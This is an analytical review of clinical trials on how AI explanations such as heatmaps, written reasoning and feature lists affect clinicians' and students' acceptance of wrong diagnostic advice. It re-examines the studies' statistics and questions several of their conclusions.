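Kayser and colleagues estimated accuracy with a statistical model of the following form:

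log-odds of a correct answer = advice + explanation type + explanation correctness + reader + film

The log-odds are ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], where p is the probability of a correct answer. In the full model, the effect of each type of explanation also depends on how correct the explanation was and on whether the advice was right. The last two terms account for differences in reader skill and film difficulty.

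According to the model, films varied more in difficulty than readers did in skill. If a typical reader has a 70% chance of being right about an average film, that chance falls to about 58% for a film one standard deviation harder. A reader one standard deviation weaker has a 65% chance with the average film. The results for wrong advice may therefore depend heavily on which 24 films the team chose.

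Accuracy over all 80 films did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants who saw text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text with a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a map alone. The team concluded that text alone leads to overreliance.

Both of those comparisons are with other explanations. The increase in overreliance that the team reports relative to advice alone comes from the misleading cell, where the advice was wrong but the explanation was comparatively correct. In that cell, participants with text explanations agreed with the AI 10.1 points more often than participants with no explanation. This result bears most directly on the invented case, because a true statement about the film made people more willing to accept a false diagnosis.

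The estimate is fragile, though. Even if the 24 films with wrong advice split evenly, only 12 would fall into the misleading cell. The two groups also didn't judge exactly the same films. The team sorted films by the rating of the text for participants who saw text, and by the average rating of each film's three explanations for participants who saw no explanation. The model adjusts for film difficulty, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

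When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, participants with text were instead 6.6 points more accurate than those with a map and 5.7 points more accurate than those with both. The simplest interpretation of these results is that text made participants more likely to agree with the AI. They agreed with it 67.3% of the time when they had text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other three conditions.

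A rough calculation shows how this could leave overall accuracy unchanged. Suppose that text lowered accuracy on wrong advice by 6 points compared with the average of the other conditions. Wrong advice made up 30% of cases, so this accounts for 1.8 points of the 3.5-point rise in agreement. The other 1.7 points must come from accepting right advice more often, by about 2.4 points in those cases (1.7 ÷ 0.7). Overall accuracy therefore gains 1.7 points and loses 1.8, which nearly cancel out.

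The net effect of text would depend on how often the AI system was right. If the two effects stayed the same size, text would raise accuracy by about 1.6 points with a system that was right 90% of the time and lower it by about 1.8 points with one that was right half the time. In both cases, text would not make clinicians better at telling the system's good advice from its bad advice.

### Text and maps together

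The team calls an explanation "insightful" when it and the advice are both correct or both wrong (the convincing and revealing cells), and "deceptive" when only one of them is correct (the other two cells). Compared with no explanation, deceptive maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and deceptive combinations of text and map lowered it by 3.9 points (p = 0.06).

Insightful combinations raised accuracy by 7.1 points compared with text alone and by 4.5 points compared with maps alone. The paper reports the gain over no explanation as 6.3 points in one passage and 4.3 in another, apparently for the same comparison.

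One possible reason is that a misplaced patch of colour is easier to notice than a false sentence. When participants correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated less correct maps as more useful, but they did not do this with text or with maps and text combined. A reader can see at once that something is wrong if the map highlights the heart while the AI proposes pneumonia, but has to search the film to check a sentence about a faint opacity.

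A clinician can't choose to receive only insightful explanations, since that would require knowing whether the advice was right. Across all the films, the losses from deceptive combinations offset much of the gain. But the overall result also reflects how the team chose 80 of 160 films, which was to make sure explanations of every quality were well represented. A hospital might see a different mix. If a system's explanations were usually wrong when its diagnoses were wrong, more of them would be insightful, and showing text and map together could improve accuracy overall.

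Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons, and some would be expected to reach significance by chance. In an appendix, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment, which sets stricter thresholds to limit the expected share of false positives among significant results. Some effects then lost significance, but the benefit of insightful combinations remained significant. The harms of text alone could more easily lose significance under such an adjustment, because they are reported only as having unadjusted p-values below 0.05, while the main comparisons showing the benefit of combinations had p-values below 0.005.

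The team registered its study in advance and used pilot studies to determine how many participants it needed, which makes it less likely that the researchers searched the data for a striking result. Text alone probably increased overreliance in this trial, but the evidence is weaker than the abstract's phrase "significant over-reliance" suggests.

### Readers preferred the text

At the end, participants ranked the four supposed AI models.

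| Condition | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Text and map | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

Text had the best average rank, although slightly more people put the combination first. Maps ranked last, below having no explanation. On average, participants thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both were equally accurate. Text also scored highest on all five qualities in the final survey, including trust and how clear the AI's reasons for a diagnosis were.

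People liked the text explanations and disliked the maps, but they did worse with the text when the AI's advice was wrong. A hospital that chose between the two by asking its staff would have picked the one that left them more exposed to the AI's errors.

Participants also rated how useful each explanation was as they worked. They gave higher ratings when they agreed with the AI, and the difference was larger for text than for maps. When they had accepted wrong advice, they tended to rate factually correct explanations as more useful. The true findings had apparently helped persuade them of the wrong diagnosis.

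Participants spent longer on cases with explanations. They averaged 36.0 seconds on a case with no explanation, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. The correctness of the explanation made no significant difference to these times, so poor explanations did not prompt closer inspection.

### Heatmaps that showed a biased model's mistake

Wrong advice should be easier to spot when its explanation is bad than when it is good. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a trial that *JAMA* published in 2023. They deliberately trained biased models and gave clinicians heatmaps that showed the models relying on the wrong features. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted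 irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in old age but is not a sign of pneumonia.

The researchers therefore intended these heatmaps to show the actual source of the error. The trial complements Kayser and colleagues' work, which did not examine whether explanations gave the real reasons. It also tested a policy idea from US regulators, who have called for medical AI's logic to be open to review in the hope that clinicians will notice when it is bad.

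The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Miliard writes in *JAMA research* that everyone first assessed two patients without AI. They then saw three patients with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with these predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

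Without AI, clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions alone caused the 11.3-point decline, and showing clinicians heatmaps as well reduced it by only 2.2 points. Suman Pal, a physician who was not involved in the research, told The Hospitalist that the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. Much of the decline came from lower specificity, which means clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

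Random assignment determined who saw heatmaps, so this design separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. The comparison with the baseline is less reliable because the patients without AI always came first, and practice or fatigue could have affected later answers. Those effects would apply equally to both groups, so they don't undermine the comparison between them.

The trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from the heatmaps. Each clinician saw three biased predictions and made three assessments per patient, which gives about 2,000 assessments in each group. If they were all independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.2-point difference would run from roughly −0.8 to 5.2 points. The true interval must be wider, because answers from the same clinician tend to be alike. The heatmaps could therefore have prevented almost half of the drop in accuracy caused by the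 biased predictions, or none of it.

The average may also understate the biased models' effect on particular diagnoses, because accuracy covered all three conditions for every patient. If a model was wrong only about pneumonia, its effect on the pneumonia assessments could have been considerably larger than 11.3 points.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the obviously irrelevant heatmaps and stop relying on the predictions. Clinicians may not have done so partly because a heatmap gives no reason in words. When it highlights a bone, the clinician has to work out that the bone looks thin, that thin bone goes with age, and that the model has used age as a shortcut to predict pneumonia. Jabbour similarly observes in the University of Michigan's account that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. The trial did not test whether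 stating the shortcut in a sentence would have worked better.

Heatmaps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports that their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and saliency maps, and that the last increase was not significant. These averages combine cases with right and wrong advice, so they could hide opposite effects like those that cancelled out in the chest X-ray trial. The neurosurgeons also went through the three conditions one after another, so the effect of the maps is hard to separate from that of practice.

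### A box on the film or a similar case

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of visual explanation in a 2024 study of 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant, according to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*. Some saw "local" explanations, which boxed the part of the X-ray that supposedly mattered, while others saw "global" explanations, which showed a similar X-ray from an earlier patient with the proposed diagnosis.

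Radiologists on the research team prepared both kinds of explanation, and there was no network behind them. The study therefore measures how physicians respond to a box or a matching film, but it can't show whether an explanation reflects a model's real reasons.

Each physician received correct advice on six films and wrong advice on two, chosen at random, so the same film came with correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses.

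| Advice | Box on the film | Similar earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Across eight films, physicians were right about nine times in ten when the advice was correct and about one time in four when it was wrong. Every film appeared with both kinds of advice, so differences in difficulty between films cannot explain this gap. The gap is much larger than either difference between the types of explanation.

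Boxes improved accuracy when the advice was right. For one film of a broken rib, 64% of physicians made the correct diagnosis when a box marked the fracture, compared with 46% of those shown a similar case instead. The box directs physicians to a fracture they might have overlooked so that they can verify it, while another patient's film does not show them where to look.

When the advice was wrong, physicians with boxes did 2.5 points worse, but the difference was not significant. Only 429 readings involved wrong advice. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better, so substantial harm remains possible.

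The study's warning about overreliance depends mainly on a different measure, which the team calls "simple trust". It combines whether physicians followed the advice with how quickly they did so, as agreement per second. Boxes raised it for both right and wrong advice. But the measure also rises when physicians work faster, so one who agrees after 20 seconds scores 20% higher than one who agrees after 24. When the advice was wrong, physicians spent an average of about 20 seconds on it with a box and 24 seconds with a similar case. Some of that difference may be overreliance, and some may be the time it takes to examine a second film.

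Every physician in this trial saw one of the two kinds of explanation, so the trial can't show whether boxes made wrong advice more persuasive than it would have been alone, or whether similar cases made it less persuasive. An earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared advice with and without marks on the X-ray, but all of its advice was correct.

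### Lower confidence in diagnoses from faces

A small study of genetic syndromes raises the more hopeful possibility that explanations might make clinicians less sure of themselves when the AI is wrong. Some genetic syndromes alter the shape of the face, which geneticists use as a clue. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) had 31 medical geneticists diagnose children from photographs of their faces, choosing between five syndromes and "unaffected".

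Each geneticist first diagnosed a photograph without the AI and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They then saw the AI's probability for each option and answered again. Thirteen of them also saw a saliency map and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had contributed to the prediction. The other 18 geneticists saw only the probabilities. The AI was wrong on a third of the 18 photographs.

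Wrong predictions did about as much harm with explanations as without them. The researchers counted +1 when a geneticist changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one, −1 for the reverse and 0 otherwise. After wrong predictions, the average was −0.213 without explanations and −0.205 with them, a net loss in both groups of about one correct diagnosis for every five photographs. After right predictions, the average gain was 0.190 without explanations and 0.146 with them, but the difference was not significant.

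The two groups' confidence seemed to differ more. After wrong predictions, average confidence fell by 0.056 points without explanations and 0.154 points with them. After right predictions, it rose by 0.296 points without explanations and 0.409 points with them. Sümer and colleagues suggest that explanations made participants more critical of false predictions and less likely to be misled.

The figures give little support to that interpretation. If everyone rated every photograph, the geneticists with heatmaps gave 78 confidence ratings after wrong predictions, and those ratings fell by a total of about 12 steps on the scale. The other group gave 108 ratings, which fell by a total of about 6 steps. A few hesitant people could explain the difference. The team reports no significance test for it and acknowledges that the errors are large.

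The ratings also measured geneticists' confidence in their own final diagnosis, right or wrong. A fall in confidence is welcome if the geneticist has adopted the AI's mistake, since doubt might lead to a genetic test or a second opinion, but unwelcome if the geneticist has kept the right diagnosis. An average over both cases cannot show which happened. Explanations did not reduce the number of geneticists misled, so any extra doubt did not protect them within the study.

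As in the JAMA trial, random assignment to the two groups makes it possible to separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice. Because participants first made a diagnosis unaided, the study also shows who changed their mind after seeing the AI's prediction. Its weakness is the small number of geneticists and photographs. The study is a preprint, and some participants did not finish all of the tasks.

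Most of the geneticists did not find the explanations helpful. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated the usefulness of saliency maps at −0.44 on average and that of the AI's probabilities at 0.54. Of the 11 who commented on the tools, seven described them as unhelpful and two said they did not know how to use them. Either doubt about an AI's diagnosis or annoyance with an unfamiliar display could lower a confidence rating.

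Sümer and colleagues describe one photograph whose heatmap contained a clue to the AI's error. The child had Kabuki syndrome, but the AI gave 22q11.2 deletion syndrome a probability of 89.5%. The heatmap highlighted the eyebrows, which often have a characteristic shape in Kabuki syndrome. An expert on the team thought that many clinicians might not know this and that the highlighting might have distracted them or made them doubt the right diagnosis. Geneticists who saw the heatmap were less confident about this child than those who saw only the probabilities, but their accuracy also fell further than the other group's.

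## Trials with written reasoning and feature lists

A heatmap can only draw attention to part of an image, while a written explanation can give reasons for a diagnosis. A list of the patient features behind a recommendation can also do this, to a lesser degree. Five trials tested how clinicians or students respond to such reasons or to wrong written advice. Only one, on antidepressants, compared wrong advice with reasons to the same kind of wrong advice without them, as Khanna and colleagues did with their 257 medical students.

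### Three formats for a radiological diagnosis

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

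The team randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 worked without AI. The other three saw diagnoses from GPT-4, a model now several generations old, and the team left GPT-4's errors in. A second group of 24 saw a short answer with little or no reasoning. A group of 30 saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a brief justification for each. A group of 23 saw step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

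Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy the most. Radiologists who saw it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The short answer added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the steps were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

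That conclusion is about wrong advice, so we should see it in how often radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses. The table shows how often their diagnosis matched GPT-4's. Where GPT-4 gave a list of diagnoses, the table counts only matches with the first one.

| Format | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
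|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Steps | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read the steps accepted wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the short answer accepted them 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, about 28% overall. The steps therefore did not make radiologists any better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis than the short answer did, and they look protective only when compared with the list.

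### Where the gain came from

GPT-4 diagnosed each case separately for each format. It got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its steps and 15 when it gave a short answer. Radiologists in the two groups therefore received different advice, whereas readers in Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray trial received the same advice.

When GPT-4 is right, matching its diagnosis means being right, so the table also gives the radiologists' accuracy in those cases. Combining its first two columns gives about 92% with steps and 89% with the short answer. The cases with right advice then contributed the following to each group's overall accuracy:

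steps: 0.80 × 92.4% = 73.9 points

short answer: 0.75 × 88.9% = 66.7 points

The difference is 7.2 points, which is the whole reported advantage. About 4.4 points come from the extra case that GPT-4 got right and the other 2.8 from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses slightly more often, so none of the advantage comes from catching errors.

When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the model was right, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with steps as with the short answer. But this figure averages over right and wrong advice, and most of the effect could come from right advice, for which the odds calculated from the table are about 1.5 times as high. In another check, the team kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and the explanation were equally right or equally wrong in all formats. Accuracy was then 94.0% with steps, 95.8% with the list and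 89.6% with the short answer, and the steps had no significant effect. With accuracy that high, almost all of these cases must have had right advice, so the check provides little evidence about wrong advice.

Radiologists could also reject a wrong diagnosis without finding the right one, since some of the cases were hard. The paper doesn't report accuracy for wrong advice, but it states that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. If those who read the steps were less than 80% accurate overall, and 73.9 points of that came from cases where GPT-4 was right, they can have been right in at most about 30% of the cases where it was wrong. They rejected its diagnosis in 70% of those cases, so in many of them they must have replaced one wrong answer with another.

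### A list of alternatives did not help

Radiologists who saw a list of rival diagnoses accepted a wrong first diagnosis at least 63% of the time. In the invented case of the woman with the collapsed lung, her physician might have checked the fissure if the system had listed atelectasis below pneumonia, but the radiologists' results suggest that such a list may not be enough.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop considering anything that isn't on it. This could explain why physicians missed diagnoses that GPT-4 had left out. It doesn't explain why they preferred the first diagnosis when the right one was further down the list, as it was in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong.

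The wrong diagnoses may also have differed between formats. The list had seven wrong first diagnoses, compared with five wrong short answers and four wrong conclusions after steps. If the extra ones were mistakes that radiologists tend to make anyway, radiologists would often agree with them without having been persuaded by the list. The paper does not report how often radiologists without AI made the same mistakes. The gap between 30% and 63–80% is large, but I would not attribute all of it to format.

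### Faulty reasons for a right diagnosis

The paper mentions its most relevant result only in passing. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, acceptance was no lower if the written steps contained errors: radiologists accepted 94.0% of these diagnoses, compared with 90.8% when the steps were correct. The percentages are consistent with eight cases of each kind, so half of the right diagnoses seem to have come with faulty reasoning.

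Radiologists may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed them and sensibly accepted the diagnosis because the image supported it. With the short answer, acceptance fell from 90.1% to 81.2% when the explanation was faulty, but the lower figure seems to rest on only two cases. For explanations to expose errors, radiologists would have to treat the quality of the reasoning as evidence about the diagnosis, and these results don't show that they did.

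### Physicians with flawed ChatGPT suggestions

Some trials vary only whether the advice is right, so they cannot isolate the effect of the explanation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. The main outcome, a composite score for diagnostic reasoning, was significantly lower in the group with flawed suggestions.

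This trial measures the effect of wrong advice, not of the explanation, because both groups read ChatGPT's prose and nobody saw a flawed suggestion without its reasons.

The comparison also can't show how much wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy below their unaided level. Both groups had ChatGPT, so the gap between them combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help the other group got from right ones. The physicians given flawed suggestions might have scored the same without ChatGPT. I think that is unlikely, because wrong advice often lowered accuracy in the imaging trials, but only a third group without ChatGPT could rule it out.

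The trial probably understates how much the errors affected physicians who read the suggestions, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, the effect on them was about 1.4 times the average effect (1 ÷ 0.7). Making ChatGPT optional is also closer to ordinary practice than showing everyone its advice. The errors clearly affected these physicians despite their training, but the training may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

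### Misleading explanations and novice students

Teng and colleagues varied the explanations in their trial of 111 medical students, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The students had finished their foundational courses but had not begun their main clinical rotations. They answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The three groups of 37 received either no explanations, correct explanations, or misleading explanations of similar length and format. Many of the misleading explanations started from true premises and drew a false conclusion.

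Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives the results for each group.

| Group | Correct answers | Confidence (1–3) | Wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct explanation | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading explanation | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Questions of this type usually have five options, in which case guessing would get about 20% right. The students without explanations did hardly better than that. The material was far above the students' level, so they had little knowledge to help them resist a misleading explanation, and the result may not apply to physicians who know the subject.

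Students who read the misleading explanations got 91% of answers wrong, and 70% of those wrong answers were the option the explanation promoted. They therefore chose the promoted option about 64% of the time, compared with about 20% for students without explanations. The gap was larger on the most persuasive questions (82% versus 18%) than on the less persuasive ones (42% versus 23%).

Strangely, correct explanations had almost no effect. Students who saw them chose the right option 23% of the time, two percentage points more than students who had no help. Students chose the promoted option 64% of the time when it was wrong, and since they could barely tell the difference, one would expect a similar rate when it was right. Khanna and colleagues' students, by contrast, adopted most of the right answers that an explanation argued for.

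The misleading and correct explanations probably differed in more than accuracy. The misleading ones promoted a particular option, while the correct ones may have described the relevant medicine without pointing so clearly to an answer. Teng and colleagues emphasise that the harm from false explanations exceeded the benefit from correct ones, but if the texts differed in this way, that gap comes partly from how the team wrote them. The finding that misleading explanations did harm does not depend on this comparison. The team acknowledges that using only fully correct and fully incorrect explanations may overstate the effect in practice.

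The students without explanations seem to have had no recommendation either, since they picked the promoted option about as often as chance would predict. The trial therefore compares getting a wrong answer and an argument for it with getting no advice. As in the ChatGPT trial, it is unknown how much of the damage came from the argument rather than the wrong answer.

Students' confidence rose by about half a point on the three-point scale, whether the explanations were correct or misleading. Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both cases, so they could not have used their confidence to decide which answers to check.

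### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, included the comparison that these trials lack. They asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw 17 scenarios, five with no recommendation, eight with a right one and four with a wrong one. The researchers told participants that every recommendation came from a different machine-learning model, but had simulated all the recommendations.

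The recommendations came in four versions:

- no explanation
- a placebo, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes
- a feature list, which highlighted four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction
- prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia

Five psychopharmacologists rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst choice (0). A clinician's score was the experts' most common rating of the drug the clinician picked. A wrong recommendation put a poor drug at the top of a list of five and left the other four unchanged. For a patient with hypertensive heart disease, the poor drug was venlafaxine, which guidelines disfavour for such patients.

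| Recommendation | No explanation | Placebo | Feature list | Prescribing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.394 | 0.357 | 0.397 | 0.390 |
| Wrong | 0.298 | 0.311 | 0.262 | 0.327 |

Without any recommendation, the average score was 0.357. A wrong recommendation with a feature list lowered it to 0.262. Of the four wrong versions, only this one differed significantly from the baseline.

The baseline included no advice, so the total drop of 0.095 does not prove that feature lists make wrong advice more persuasive. Roughly three-fifths of the drop occurred with the wrong recommendation alone. The score was a further 0.036 lower when the same kind of wrong advice came with a feature list (0.262 versus 0.298). From the published confidence intervals, I estimate that the true effect of the feature list could be anywhere from a loss of about 0.10 to a gain of 0.03, so the further drop may be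 due to the explanation or to chance.

Later authors have sometimes overlooked this. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment for the claim that specific explanations seem to make clinicians more likely to follow wrong recommendations. The figures point in that direction for feature lists but in the opposite direction for prescribing rules, where the score was 0.327.

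McCradden (2021), in *When is accuracy off-target?*, offers a reason why feature lists might persuade clinicians. Clinicians weigh general medical evidence against the circumstances of the individual patient, and a list of the patient's own features gives the impression that the model has done the same. But these recommendations reported only how likely the patient was to stay on the drug or drop out. Like the phrase "consistent with", the lists can also highlight facts that may not favour the recommended drug over its rivals. A prescribing rule at least links a fact to a drug, and a clinician can check that link. The experiment was too small to show that this difference matters, because each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation with each type of explanation.

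McCradden also questions the scoring. Two reasonable psychiatrists may choose different antidepressants because one patient fears weight gain and another can't afford the newer drug, so disagreement with a panel is weaker evidence of error in prescribing than in diagnosis. Such differences would add noise to all the scores without favouring one type of explanation.

The clinicians paid little attention to any of the advice. They averaged a score of 0.384, where following every right recommendation would have earned 1. An explanation can't mislead people much if they mostly ignore the recommendation, so the effect might have been larger among clinicians who relied more on the system. The clinicians' confidence averaged 3.67 out of 5 both without a recommendation and after a wrong one with a feature list.

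### Shuffled reasons for an insulin dose

Unlike these trials, a small test of insulin dosing deliberately gave clinicians good advice with reasons that made no sense, so it comes closest to directly testing whether they notice when the reasons don't fit.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The system explains each dose with a list of the ten most important items, such as a glucose reading after lunch or the previous day's injection, and shows how much each one raised or lowered the dose. Some items are pairs of features, because the effect of a glucose reading depends on how much insulin the patient had received.

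In the main study, four junior and four senior clinicians set doses for 40 cases, first unaided, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. An expert panel's doses served as the reference.

| | Unaided | AI dose | AI dose with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1–10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

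The explanation's own contribution to accuracy, from 1.01 to 0.89 units, was not statistically significant.

For the additional test, He and colleagues shuffled the explanations for ten cases, giving each feature a contribution that belonged to another. A high glucose reading, for example, might appear to lower the dose. Experts checked that none of the shuffled items described a rare but plausible situation. The recommended dose still came from the AI, and nobody told the clinicians that the explanations were wrong.

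When the explanations were shuffled, their benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for junior clinicians. He and colleagues show this only in a chart of a composite score, which combines changes in dose accuracy with changes in confidence, and they report no significance test. The content of the explanations probably made some difference, because the shuffled version should have helped as much as the real one if clinicians had responded only to the presence of an explanation.

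The composite score doesn't show whether any clinicians noticed that the reasons were absurd. A clinician who noticed might have lost confidence in a good dose and moved away from it. Another might have believed the reasons and adjusted the dose in the wrong direction. Both would lower the score, although only the first clinician was checking the explanation. Asking the clinicians afterwards whether the reasons had made sense would have largely distinguished the two cases.

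Researchers also have to decide which reasons count as faulty. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down from 6 to 3 units and his glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation listed this combination as lowering the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. The team therefore added medical rules to the method that generates the explanations, and the final version listed the combination as raising the dose. Experts judged 74.3% of the revised items fully correct, up from 52.5%.

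But the rules changed only the explanation, not the model that calculates the dose. If the original explanation was a bad estimate of what the model had done, the rules may have improved it. If the model had treated rising glucose as a reason for less insulin, the revised explanation hides a dangerous error by giving a sensible reason. He and colleagues measured plausibility, meaning agreement with medical knowledge, which can't distinguish between these possibilities. In either case, a clinician who checked the revised reasons would find less to object to.

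### Does visible reasoning invite deference?

Lack and colleagues argue that systems should not show users chain-of-thought reasoning at all, or only with tight limits where the stakes are high. Users often see only a summary of this reasoning. The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment.

The first part of the argument is that sentences such as "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering..." resemble human thought, so readers come to see the system as something that reasons. This alone doesn't make them defer to it. The second part is that they defer when they also believe the system knows more than they do. They then accept its output instead of weighing it with the other evidence themselves.

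Lack and colleagues say that visible reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. Their best clinical evidence comes from an earlier study of paediatric care by McCradden and colleagues. Many participants did not notice when one explanation prioritised a feature and another prioritised its opposite. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, a clear warning sign, some participants said that the model must know something they didn't. However, the study used an older kind of explanation, not written chains of reasoning.

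The radiology trial is a limited test of the argument and gives little support to either side. Radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning steps accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a short answer, so the steps did not make them much more deferential or help them catch errors. These were experienced specialists looking at images in their own field, whereas the students in Teng and colleagues' study, who had no images and little knowledge, followed misleading text most of the time.

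The table sets out what each trial can show about wrong advice.

| Trial | Participants | What the researchers varied | Same advice without an explanation? | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Format of GPT-4's output | Partly: a short answer, but not always the same diagnosis | Accepted wrong diagnoses about 28% of the time with a short answer, 30% with steps, 63–80% with a list |
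| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians with AI training | Whether ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors | No | Lower reasoning score than with error-free suggestions |
| Teng and colleagues | 111 medical students | No explanation, a correct one or a misleading one | No: the control group apparently had no advice | 9% correct, compared with 21% without an explanation |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 clinicians | Whether the recommendation was right, and type of explanation | Yes | Score of 0.262 with a feature list, 0.298 without an explanation, 0.357 without advice |
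| He and colleagues | Eight clinicians in the main study | Real or shuffled reasons for an insulin dose | Yes | Not tested: the reasons were wrong, not the dose |

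## Which readers resist a wrong explanation

Radiologists accepted about three in ten of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they read its reasoning, whereas novice students given a misleading explanation chose the option it promoted almost two-thirds of the time. Expertise could explain the difference, but the two groups also did different tasks. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of explanation on lay people, medical students and physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. According to Columbia DBMI, the physicians' accuracy held steady when they were given convincing wrong advice. They may have recognised the errors, or they may have answered so few cases correctly to begin with that wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy.

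### Three groups of readers

The 623 lay participants first studied the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that includes asymmetry, border and colour. Each participant then classified 12 photographs of skin as melanoma or nevus. The AI was right about ten of them and wrong about two.

The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, and software suggested names from a list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that appears in the skin. The AI was wrong about two or three of the 12. A group of 320 medical students did the same task.

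Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the advice. One gave only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others added a heatmap, similar photographs with the predicted diagnosis, or a textual explanation. An image classifier made the predictions. GPT-4V wrote the textual explanations from the photograph and the predicted diagnosis, giving reasons for the diagnosis even when it was wrong.

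The team also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. In the human-first order, participants diagnosed each photograph alone and then again with the advice. In the AI-first order, they saw the advice from the start and reconsidered their answer after the advice disappeared. The changes in accuracy below come from the human-first order, since only those participants gave an unaided answer.

### Lay readers followed the text

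Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI. The table shows the change in percentage points for each version of the advice.

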